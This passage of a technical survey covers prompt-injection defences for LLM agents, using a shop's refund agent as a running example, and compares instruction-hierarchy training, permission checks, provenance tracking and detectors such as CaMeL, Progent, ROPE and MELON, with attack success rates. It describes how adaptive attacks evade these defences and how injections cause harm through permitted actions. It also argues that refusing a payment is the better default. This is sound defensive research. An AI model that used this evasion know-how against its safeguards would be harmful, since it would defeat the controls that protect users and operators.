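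This is closer to a separate channel than Spotlighting or any other prompt-based method, because software assigns the role and the ticket's wording can't change it. It is still less strict than a parameterised query, because the model has to learn to use the role signal correctly. Operators also can't add it to a commercial model themselves.

### Training against an attacker that keeps improving

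Nasr and colleagues think these trained defences failed for a reason already known from image classifiers. Classifiers trained on a fixed set of attacks learned to resist those attacks and little else. They became meaningfully robust only when an attacker kept optimising against the current version of the model during training.

OpenAI has since tried this with the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, including Nasr, 2026) trained GPT-5 Mini on simple tasks with strict rules, such as never revealing a PIN. For each task, an attacking model wrote a lower-ranked message, tested it on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revised it within a fixed budget. GPT-5 Mini then tried to follow the rule despite the message. A short program scored its response, to avoid relying on a judge that GPT-5 Mini could learn to fool.

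Some of the tasks looked forbidden but were fine, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. When the team left these tasks out, the model's average score for not over-refusing fell from 95% to 83%.

Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The team also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success, and let them refine their attacks:

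| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with an output monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The output monitor is a second copy of the model that checks each response against the ranking. These are good results for an adaptive test, especially since attackers tried harder against the trained model. But the test tasks came from the same collection as the training data and involved following rules in text, not using tools. For agents, Guo and colleagues mainly report that resistance on an internal static test of injections rose from 44% to 100%. This is much weaker evidence, because the ordinary GPT-5 Mini also had a perfect static score on AgentDojo and still failed the adaptive test.

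When the team froze the trained model and kept training an automated attacker, the attacker also got steadily better at beating the model. The monitor slowed this improvement considerably. The model's training reduced its everyday quality somewhat. Its win rate in chat comparisons against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score fell from 46% to 40%.

Sandwiching made the original GPT-5 Mini more robust but slightly less capable. On the trained model, the extra measures the team tried added little robustness and reduced capability more, and some made the model worse on both. An operator who switches to a model trained this way should therefore test whether existing prompt tricks still help.

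### Which instructions conflict?

Guo and colleagues also give the ranking an exact definition. OpenAI now has four ranks for instructions: system, developer, user and tool. The system rank belongs to OpenAI itself, and an operator like the shop writes at the developer rank. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go down the ranks. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that rank i's instructions allow, then

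Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Instructions at each rank narrow the set of responses allowed by the ranks above, unless they would leave none, in which case the model ignores them. If the shop forbids refunds after thirty days and a ticket contains a demand for one after six months, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the demand.

Under this definition, a hierarchy only settles conflicts between instructions, and many injections don't look like conflicts. If a ticket asks for something the shop never thought to forbid, the request doesn't conflict with anything, so on a literal reading the agent should comply. The 2024 rule of ignoring all instructions in tool results avoids this problem, but it also stops the agent from acting on legitimate requests in those results.

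Context makes ranking harder because it can change what a message means. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that forbids sharing project details with outsiders. The same email can be plain information in one conversation and an implied request to share those details in another. The model therefore has to identify any request in a message before it can rank the message.

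Each added rank also creates more kinds of conflict for a model to learn to handle. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks, from the platform's rules down to tool outputs, which gives ten pairs that could conflict. Progress on one pair doesn't guarantee progress on another. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, accuracy on conflicts between system and user text rose from 84% to 95%, but accuracy on conflicts between system and developer text stayed at 86%.

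Hierarchy tests can also miss what happens in a working agent. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that IHEval, an earlier test that covers all the main roles, supplies the tool calls and their results in advance. The model never chooses a tool or changes anything, so a good score doesn't show how it would behave if it could, for example, issue refunds.

### Injection results in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. The table gives some recent injection results from system cards and related tests. A dash marks an unclear detail.

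| Model and setting | Who ran the test | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 19 agent scenarios | Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute | 1 | – | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same scenarios | Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute | 1 | – | about 18% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, coding | Anthropic | 200 per scenario, adaptive | – | 0.41% |
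| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | Anthropic | 200 per scenario, adaptive | – | 2.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct injection | OpenAI | – | – | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection | OpenAI | – | – | 3.77% |
| Gemini 2.5, email | Google DeepMind | Adaptive search | – | 53.6% |
| GPT-5, AgentDojo | Meta and UC Berkeley | 1, static | Sandwiching, plus any in the API | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AgentDojo | Meta and UC Berkeley | 1, static | Sandwiching, plus any in the API | 2.3% |

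The first two rows come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, and the coding figures come from Digital Applied (2026), a company that summarised the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card. If the 0.41% is a share of scenarios, the model is very robust, but if it is a share of attempts, and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

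Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark and came between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in tests of coding and computer use. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that the card reports this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both accounts can be right, since a model can improve on one benchmark and get worse on others. The test closest to an organisation's own use is therefore a better guide than the headline.

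OpenAI's attacks came from GPT-Red, a model it trained to find injections. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the percentages are shares of attack attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in a real product. The indirect rate, which is the one that matters for a support agent, is about 75 times the direct rate. OpenAI describes its later model GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol".

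The Gemini 2.5 figure is older. Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned the model on injections from an automated attacker, with little loss of performance on normal tasks. SecurityWeek reports that one adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

The table can't show which developer's models are safest, because the attackers, tasks and numbers of attempts all differ. Even for one model, the type of task can change the result a lot. In Chen and colleagues' static tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro almost never made the attacker's tool call in AgentDojo. In another benchmark, where the injected instructions were harmless and unrelated to the task, at least one of six attempts worked on 53% of the examples with GPT-5 and 75% with Gemini 3 Pro. Perhaps their training, or hidden safeguards, target harmful actions rather than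 injected instructions in general. This is a worry for an agent that issues refunds, because a refund request looks harmless.

### What a trained preference can guarantee

Training changes how likely a model is to give each response, but doesn't make any response impossible. SecAlign's loss falls as the unwanted response becomes less likely on the training examples, and developers hope the same happens on inputs nobody has tried. They can test only a sample of inputs, while an attacker can search for others that still produce the unwanted response.

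A lower failure rate can still be very useful. If a model fails on 0.4% of attempts instead of 1.5%, an attacker will usually have to make more attempts, which gives the shop more time to notice a customer who keeps sending odd tickets. The protection also covers new tools without anyone writing rules for them. It may well be enough for an agent that only drafts replies for a clerk to check.

Training a model to rank its inputs would not justify removing the software cap on refunds, which applies whatever the model writes. The ranking also does not help when a customer lies about a broken kettle, because the ticket then contains no instruction for the model to ignore, only a false statement that the agent cannot check.

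## Checking roles and permissions before each action

A malicious ticket will sometimes get the model to request the wrong refund, however well the model was trained. Before any payment, ordinary software checks the request against policy, then runs it, blocks it or passes it to a person.

### One refund request at the policy check

In the kettle example, the model calls the refund tool with an order number, an amount and a payment card. The software needs four facts to decide whether to allow the call.

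| Question | Where the software finds the answer | The kettle refund |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent sent the call? | The credential attached to the call | The support agent |
| For whom is it acting? | The login session that started the run | A clerk, who may refund up to £100 |
| Which tool, with which arguments? | The call itself, compared with the shop's lists and limits | The refund tool, for £40, on an order that belongs to the customer who sent the ticket |
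| Where did the arguments come from? | Provenance records, which track the source of each value | The order number came from the ticket and the card from the shop's payment records |

All four answers are acceptable, so the software pays. If the card number had come from the ticket, the software could have refused the call or asked the clerk.

None of these answers should come from the model's output. For example, the ticket system already records which account sent the ticket. If the software instead took the customer's name from the model's output, a ticket could supply a false one.

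Operators can easily forget to check whose request an agent is carrying out. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an update agent with broad write access to a company's devices. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to. Software that checked the requester's permissions as well as the agent's would have blocked the deletion.

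### Identities, roles and short-lived credentials

The six agencies advise operators to give every agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys. If several agents share one permanent key, anyone who steals it can pose as any of them, and the logs won't show which agent did what. The operator keeps a registry of known agents and denies access to any agent or key not listed in it.

An access role is a named set of permissions, distinct from the message roles inside a model. The agencies suggest separating roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". In the shop, a reader could open tickets and account records, while only an actuator could pay refunds.

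An allow-list specifies the tools and versions that a role may use, and the software blocks everything else. A shop has perhaps a dozen tools, so the list can be complete, unlike a deny-list of suspicious phrases.

Least privilege also applies to the arguments a tool accepts. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can open everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The shop could narrow its lookup tool by having it take a ticket number and return only the record of the customer on that ticket. The tool would then have no argument in which an injected request could name another customer.

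Credentials should expire when the job ends, and the agencies want high-impact actions to require a new credential, issued when the action is taken. Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a stolen credential, but they do little against an injection during the task, because the agent's credential is still valid then. Agents should also be unable to change their own privileges.

### Why a check at start-up fails

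In the agencies' support-ticket scenario, an agent kept relying on permission decisions stored at start-up. Those decisions applied to the agent in general and couldn't take account of which customer a later request concerned, who initiated it or what text the agent had just read. The agencies therefore recommend a central service that decides whether to allow each request.

The check before each action has to use the facts of that particular call, such as whether the order belongs to the ticket's customer. If the rule says only that the support agent may pay refunds, repeating the check adds little, because the answer will be the same every time unless somebody has withdrawn the permission.

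### Lowering privileges to the author's level

The rule that David C passed on, of lowering a model's privileges to the author's level, is much stricter. If A(x) is the set of actions that x may take, an agent that works for a clerk and has read a customer's ticket may take only the actions in

A(agent) ∩ A(clerk) ∩ A(customer)

Each additional author can only reduce the set of actions the agent may take. If the agent then reads a courier's web page, whose author has no rights at the shop, it can do only what any member of the public can, which is too little for most tasks.

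Some permission checks are easy to apply when the customer is present. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discuss a furniture retailer's chatbot that can file returns and cancel orders. They suggest requiring the customer to log in when the chatbot tries to start a return, or blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session. Either way, a customer who hijacks the chatbot can do almost nothing with it that they couldn't do on the website.

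Designers let other agents keep their privileges but restrict what untrusted text can affect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

### Six design patterns

They describe six ways to build an agent that follows this principle, at least in part.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
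|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Text in the results can do nothing, but a user's message can still select any action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted content | Change the arguments, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the model misjudge that one document |
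| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text | Corrupt the values that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Corrupt the data that passes through the program |
| Context-minimisation | Software deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

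In the dual LLM pattern, the planning model uses extracted values without seeing them. For example, if the quarantined model finds an email address, software stores it under a name such as $VAR. The planning model then requests an email to $VAR, and the software fills in the address only when it sends the email.

A fixed plan made of ordinary tools can still be dangerous. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant whose plan is to find files and then move them. An injection couldn't add a third command, but it could change which files are found and where they are moved, so that sensitive files end up on a public drive.

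Fixed plans pose another problem for the shop, because the instruction "Deal with the next ticket" doesn't specify what the ticket needs. The shop could have a quarantined model sort each ticket into refunds, delivery questions or everything else, then run a fixed procedure for that category. At worst, a hostile ticket could end up in the wrong category. This is less flexible than the original agent, but it would probably handle most of a support queue.

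Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their argument on ten case studies rather than attack success rates. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so under all their patterns the agent can't do some tasks, in order to protect the rest.

### CaMeL: a trusted program and labelled data

CaMeL (2025), from a team led by Edoardo Debenedetti, who also led AgentDojo, is the best-known version of code-then-execute. In the shop, it would work roughly like this:

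1. A planning model reads the clerk's request and writes a short program. The program opens the ticket, extracts the order number, looks up the order and pays a refund if the warehouse has scanned the return. The planner never reads the ticket.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs something from the ticket, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns only the order number.
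3. The software labels each value with its source. The order number carries the label of the customer's ticket, and the card number carries that of the shop's payment records.
4. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the shop's policy. The policy might let an order number from a ticket go to the lookup tool, but refuse a refund to a card number from a ticket.

The ticket can't add a step to the program, because the planner finished writing the program before anything opened the ticket. The labels address a separate risk, that a legitimate step might use an attacker's value. They are only as good as the policy that states which sources each tool may accept. They also don't verify the data, so a quarantined model that reads a false order number passes it on.

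CaMeL gives strong security but has a major drawback. Wen and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, along with Progent (another published defence) and their own system, AgentSys.

| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% | 0.82 million |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0.0% | 6.09 million |
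| Progent | 63.4% | 47.0% | 7.2% | 2.60 million |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% | 3.25 million |

With CaMeL, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks and used over seven times as many tokens. A stronger model than GPT-4o mini, which is small and old, might write better programs, but the model isn't the only difficulty. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed no tasks with any of four models on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks often force the agent to change its plan. It's hard to write a program in advance for a task whose later steps depend on what an email contains.

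### AgentSys: keeping tool results out of the main agent

AgentSys also uses quarantined models, but it lets the main agent choose its next step as it goes. Before each tool call, the main agent declares which fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result and returns those fields, and the pipeline discards the rest.

Wen and colleagues wanted to stop injections from staying in the agent's context, where the model processes them again at every step. They found that injections succeeded much more often when they entered the context early. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, an injection in the first result succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 15% for one in the second and 6% for one in the third.

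If a worker requests an additional tool that sends or changes something, another model first compares the request with the user's task. That model sees a list of the earlier tool calls but not their results, so an injection in those results can't reach it directly. If the model rejects the request, a sanitiser cleans the tool result and the worker tries again.

Isolation prevented more attacks than the checking model and the sanitiser combined. Without the checking model and the sanitiser, attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time, although utility fell to 56%. With both but no isolation, attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time. In an adaptive test, an automated attacker raised the attack success rate against the full system from 0.8% to 2.1% overall, and to 6.9% in the banking environment.

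Wen and colleagues call the returned values "schema-validated", which might suggest a stronger guarantee than AgentSys provides. The main agent accepts any reply that software can parse as JSON, a common data format, and a text field can still contain an instruction. The checking model also covers only the workers' calls, not the main agent's. AgentSys reduces how much hostile text reaches the main agent, but the shop would still need a separate rule for refunds.

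### Progent: policies that can shrink by themselves but not grow

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and puts a policy between it and its tools. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool under stated conditions. For example, a rule might allow refunds only if the amount is at most £50 and the order number matches the one on the ticket. The software applies the forbidding rules first and refuses any call that no rule allows. When it refuses a call, it tells the agent why so that the agent can try something else.

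Writing such a policy by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model writes it from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted content. This first policy is often too narrow. In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email, but the list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, so the policy has to be expanded. An attacker who planted an injection in one of those emails would also try to get the policy expanded.

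Progent handles this by comparing the old and new policies. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. When the model proposes a new policy P′, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) determines whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, the software applies it at once. Otherwise, the change needs approval. This guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval, even if an injection has completely fooled the model that proposes the policies.

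With GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% while maintaining utility. On Agent Security Bench, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. These runs approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. That setting is harsh, but it also means the results don't test the guarantee. They mostly show that the model writing the policies rarely proposed a harmful expansion under AgentDojo's ready-made attacks.

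Other teams reported weaker results for Progent. Wen and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 7.2%. Ma and colleagues found that an adaptive attacker succeeded more than 12% of the time on AgentDyn with two of the models. GPT-4o mini completed only 6.7% of AgentDyn's tasks with Progent, compared with 46.7% without a defence. Both teams were promoting rival systems. The results would also differ if an operator approved more or fewer expansions.

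*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, which people easily get wrong when they write them by hand. The solver can prove that one policy is narrower than another, but not that either is right for the task. If the first policy allows refunds of any size, every later policy may allow them too.

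### ROPE: checking where each value came from

Ma and colleagues designed ROPE for tasks in which the user deliberately leaves some details to be filled in from an email or a record. ROPE lets the agent change its plan and checks only the sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, in tool calls that change or send something.

Each of these arguments has a default rule for where its value may come from. Before the agent starts, a model called the router reads the user's request and adjusts the rules for the task. The strictest common rule accepts a value only if it appears in the request. Others also accept values from a sender the user named or from protected fields in the user's own records. For irreversible actions, such as deleting a code repository, the default rule accepts nothing unless the request names the target.

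Software records the source of everything the agent reads as it works, using evidence that the text can't forge, such as an authenticated sender address. The software allows a tool call only if every sensitive argument appears as a complete value in a source accepted by the rule for that argument. For example, a mention of myshop.com in a trusted source doesn't authorise a message to shop.com.

Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in attacker-writable text can never reach an argument protected by such a source rule. They also prove that rewording an injection can't change the software's decision about a given value. This is about as close as any of these defences gets to a parameterised query, though the proofs rest on three assumptions:

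- The platform's records of who wrote what are truthful.
- No attacker can write to the record fields that ROPE trusts.
- The operator's table of sensitive tools and arguments is complete.

On AgentDyn, with ROPE, attacks succeeded 0.2% to 0.3% of the time, depending on the agent's model. For GPT-4o mini, ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%, but it also lowered the share of tasks completed by ten percentage points, to 36.7%. Adaptive attacks barely raised the attack success rates. Attacks that spread a malicious goal over several steps never succeeded.

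Each task requires one additional model call, plus the software checks. The tests used Claude Opus 4.8 for that call, and cheaper routers did worse. With Gemini 3 Flash as the router, 5.8% of attacks succeeded because it loosened too many rules. When the team forbade the router from loosening any default, no attacks succeeded with any router, but agents with the cheaper ones completed only 15% to 18% of tasks.

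ROPE would perfectly enforce whichever rule the shop chose, so the shop would have to choose carefully. If the clerk named a ticket as the source for a refund, a rule that accepts values from named sources would let the customer supply any bank account, including a thief's. The refund's destination needs the rule that accepts only the shop's payment records.

### Constraining the tool call as the model writes it

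The designs so far check a tool call after the model has written it. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDA, a system that instead prevents the model from writing a forbidden call. Most language models write one token after another, but CoDA works with diffusion language models, which start from a noisy sequence of tokens and revise the whole sequence over many steps.

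At each step, CoDA looks for tool names and sensitive arguments in the model's current draft. It gives zero probability to any value the policy doesn't allow and leaves the rest of the draft alone. If only Alice may receive a report, the model can't choose another name for the recipient field. When a tool name changes, CoDA reopens its arguments so the model can rewrite them to match.

The team tested two kinds of policy on AgentDojo. People checked and revised the first kind over several rounds, partly using test results, so it is a best case. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote the second kind from the user's request alone. An adaptive attacker had up to 100 attempts per case. The table gives results for DiffusionGemma, with ranges across the three policy-writing models.

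| Environment | Attack success, no policy | Attack success, checked policy | Attack success, model-written policy | Utility under attack, no policy | Utility under attack, checked policy | Seconds per task, no policy and checked policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 95.2% | 0% | 0% | 62.9% | 66.7% | 6.1 and 6.2 |
| Workspace | 28.6% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 51.7% | 6.3 and 18.6 |
| Travel | 74.1% | 0% | 0% | 25.2% | 68.8% | 9.6 and 14.6 |
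| Banking | 77.8% | 0% | 9.0–12.5% | 54.2% | 44.4% | 4.7 and 7.4 |

Writing a policy took five to nine seconds on average and cost between one and four cents.

The policy seems to provide most of the security, and step-by-step enforcement mainly helps the agent complete its tasks. When Cardei and colleagues applied the checked policies only at the last step, attack success was still at most 1.6%, but the agent completed none of the banking tasks.

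The model-written policies' failures in banking probably occur because CoDA sometimes leaves a payment's recipient unrestricted. It normally limits the recipient to values in the user's request or in trusted account records, but there may be no such value when the user asks the agent to pay a bill whose details are in a file. ROPE refuses in such cases. In one test, it refused to let the agent pay an electricity bill because the payee's account number appeared only on the bill. Refusing is clearly the better default for payments, since leaving a bill unpaid is less harmful than allowing a payment that could go to a thief.

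CoDA guarantees that an attacker can only make the agent take actions that its policy allows, provided the policy is correct. An operator also needs a diffusion model and control over how it generates text, which rules out most commercial models.

### Harm through permitted actions

A perfect policy check still lets permitted actions through, and some of those can do harm. Ma and colleagues examined all 51 static attacks that succeeded against ROPE across both of their benchmarks:

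- In 23 cases, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. There was no tool call to check.
- In 21 cases, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague whom the user had named.
- In 7 cases, the user had left a sensitive detail to a source that the attacker could edit.

None of these contradicts the proofs, which cover only arguments protected by a source rule. A message body can't have such a rule, because its legitimate content could be almost anything. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks on the agent's text. They also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as persuading an agent to prefer one seller's product over other valid options.

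The shop's most likely loss is a refund to a customer who falsely claims that a kettle is broken, and that refund is also a permitted action. Provenance records would show that the claim came from the customer, but not whether it is true.

The checks also block legitimate work. In ROPE's tests without attacks, agents failed 215 of 411 tasks, and ROPE had refused at least one call in 96 of those. In 83 of the 96, the correct value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. A person has to decide such cases because software can't do so from provenance alone.

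### Asking a person

Operators can pass difficult cases to a person. The six agencies recommend human approval wherever a mistake would be harmful or hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an injection could bypass the human check by causing the agent to treat an action as routine.

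Progent provides the best test of careful review. When a person reviewed the first policy and every proposed expansion, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so this required far fewer decisions than approving every tool call. Even at that rate, if a busy shop's agent handled 200 tickets a day and proposed five updates per ticket, a clerk would have 60 expansions to review each day.

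A clerk who sees 60 harmless requests a day may stop reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, but they give no measurements. Progent's automatic-approval runs provide a rough substitute by simulating a reviewer who accepts everything. Attack success was 1.0% in those runs, compared with zero under careful review. The difference is small because the attacks rarely produced a harmful expansion of permissions to approve. A stronger attacker could do much more damage through an inattentive clerk.

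Even a person who checks each action carefully can miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an outgoing email can carry stolen data in characters that don't appear on the screen, and that non-experts can't understand many computer commands. Reviewing an email through a voice assistant is harder still. They suggest that tracking which data led to an action could make human checks more efficient.

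The approval screen should therefore show the clerk facts from the shop's own software, not the agent's summary. For a refund, these would include the amount, the account it is going to, where those account details came from and whether the warehouse has the kettle. To reduce the number of requests, the shop can let the software approve small refunds that have a warehouse scan and refuse any payment to a new account. The clerk would then mostly review refunds for cracked kettles, which are worth a person's time to judge.

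## Verifying instructions and matching actions to the task

A permission check can establish that the shop's agent is allowed to pay a £40 refund, but not whether the instruction came from someone authorised to give it, or whether the refund is part of the task the clerk set. These last two questions need separate answers, because a genuine instruction from the manager may have nothing to do with the ticket, and a stranger's ticket may contain the order number the clerk's task requires.

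Cryptography can verify who gave an instruction if that person or program holds a key, but no comparable method can establish whether an action fits a task. The published checks for this rely on a language model's judgement or compare what a model does under different conditions.

### Signed instructions and task definitions

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The shop's manager keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to the pipeline. To sign the system instructions, the manager's software computes a short fingerprint of the text and uses the private key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. Before each run, the pipeline computes the fingerprint again and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If somebody has changed the refund limit from £50 to £5,000, the check fails and the pipeline does not start.

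ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend signing authorised commands and instructions, and adding integrity checks to task definitions and constraints. In the shop, a task definition might record that a named clerk asked the agent to handle one ticket and may approve refunds of up to £100. If the ticket system signs the definition when the clerk starts the run, the payment software can check it later without relying on the agent's account of the request.

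Messages between agents need similar protection because attackers could alter, replay or forge them, the agencies warn. A signature exposes alterations and forgeries but not replays, since a copied message approving a £40 refund still has a valid signature. The agencies therefore want freshness checks as well. The sender can put a unique number and the time in each message, and the receiver can reject duplicates and old messages. The agent should also supply a fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before every privileged call.

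They also recommend mutual TLS, in which both programs present certificates when they connect, "to ensure non-repudiation". Mutual TLS lets each program verify the other's identity, but it doesn't provide non-repudiation. Both ends share the keys that protect the messages, so neither can later prove to an outsider which of them wrote a given message. A shop that wants such proof needs a signature on each message.

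These old, reliable techniques stop attackers who can edit stored text or interfere with messages, but they do very little against a hostile ticket. A valid signature proves who approved a text and that nobody has changed it since. The model still reads the signed instructions and the unsigned ticket as one sequence of tokens, so a ticket can hijack the agent while every signature in the pipeline remains valid. The pipeline can refuse to load an unsigned policy file, but it has to accept unsigned tickets because the shop bought the agent to read them.

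Giving agents their own signing keys can make a bad request look more legitimate. Suppose one agent sorts tickets and another pays refunds. If a hostile ticket misleads the sorting agent into requesting an undeserved refund, the sorting agent will sign the request as usual, and the refund agent will receive an authentic message from a known sender. The signature will help later investigations, but to stop the payment, the refund agent would have to compare the request with the clerk's original task.

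### FATH: secret tags inside the prompt

*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to bring authentication into the prompt. For each request, the software generates five tags with HMAC, a standard function that combines a secret key with a message. Two tags mark the user's instruction and the outside text. In the model's output, the other three mark its reasoning, its answer to the user, and its answers to any other instructions.

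Unusually, the prompt tells the model to answer every instruction it finds, including injected ones, and to put each answer under the right tag. Software then discards everything except the answer to the user. Wang and colleagues chose this design because an instruction to ignore additional instructions competes with an attacker's instruction to ignore the previous ones. The tags change with every request, so the attacker can't write them in advance.

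With GPT-3.5, at most 2% of ready-made attacks succeeded, and none of the adaptive attacks did. With Llama 3 8B, adaptive attacks succeeded 26% to 34% of the time, depending on the attacker's goal. On the InjecAgent benchmark, no attack succeeded with either model, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise researchers to stop using it.

The Llama result shows the weak point of the design. Software can check that a tag is genuine, but the model selects the answer that goes under it. A model that mistakes the attacker's instruction for the user's will use a valid tag to label the wrong answer as authorised.

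FATH needs no extra model calls, only a longer prompt with worked examples. With the defence, a language model rated GPT-3.5's answers 6.9 out of 10, down from 7.9 without it, and Llama 3's answers 6.7, down from 8.3. Someone also has to design the prompts by hand for each application. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 are now very old, and newer models would probably follow the labelling rules more reliably, but an operator would have to test that.

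### Task Shield: scoring each step against the user's goals

The most direct way to match actions to a task is to have a model check them against it. *The Task Shield* (2024) describes a system that does this while the agent runs. A language model extracts the instructions the agent encounters and scores whether each one contributes to the user's goals. The system then blocks steps that don't. If the clerk's goal is to resolve a complaint about a kettle, the system should allow the agent to look up the order but block it from exporting the customer list.

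Checking actions against the task catches unrelated actions, however the attacker words the request. It is less effective at catching the right action with the wrong details. For example, when the task is to refund a customer, a refund to the attacker's bank account looks much like a legitimate step.

*The Task Shield* acknowledges that the system may work less well with weaker models and is susceptible to adaptive attacks, because it relies on a language model for both the extraction and the scoring. The cost of queries also limited the experiments to one benchmark and one family of models. In later tests with GPT-4o as the agent's model, reported in *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), about one in 20 static attacks succeeded against Task Shield, compared with about one in four without a defence.

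### MELON: a second run without the user's request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects injections without asking for a judgement. If an injection has taken over the agent, the next action depends mainly on the injected text rather than the user's request, so the same action should appear even if that request is missing.

At each step, the pipeline runs the model twice. The original run has the user's request, the earlier actions and the tool results. The masked run has only the tool results, merged into one text, with a neutral task such as summarising the content and carrying out any instructions in it. Harmless tool results should lead to a summary and no tool calls. If the masked run does make tool calls, the software stores them in a list H and compares them with each call c that the original run proposes:

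stop the agent if sim(c, h) > 0.8 for any h in H

The similarity score compares short descriptions of the two calls, so trivial differences in wording don't matter. For emails, it compares the recipient but not the body. The list keeps calls from earlier steps because the masked run has no user task to do first, so it often reaches the attacker's task sooner.

A simpler rule would stop the agent whenever the masked run called any tool. Zhu and colleagues rejected it because many injections fail to redirect the original run, and stopping the agent in those cases would needlessly abandon the user's task.

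With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON cut the average success rate of four static attacks from 16.1% to 0.2%. Utility fell from 69.1% to 58.8% under attack, and from 80.4% to 68.0% without an attack. The defence roughly doubles the number of model calls, though the two runs can happen in parallel. Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that evaded MELON on three models. In 73% of them, the attacker's goal was to influence the agent's reply, so there was no tool call to compare.

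The paper's subtitle calls the defence "provable". This refers to a version with many masked runs, each with a different neutral task, whose similarity scores the software averages. If the average score for attacks is μ and the threshold is θ, the chance that n runs miss an attack is at most

exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 runs, the bound is about 0.03%. But it assumes that the runs' errors are independent, which is doubtful when they all read the same hostile text. It also assumes that attacks keep scoring above the threshold on average, which an adaptive attacker will try to prevent. An operator would also have to pay for 100 extra runs at every step.

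Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and 95% when the testers knew the design. A separate team that developed a rival defence measured adaptive attack success rates of 82% with up to 200 attempts per case and 90% with up to 500.

### AttriGuard: weakening the outside text

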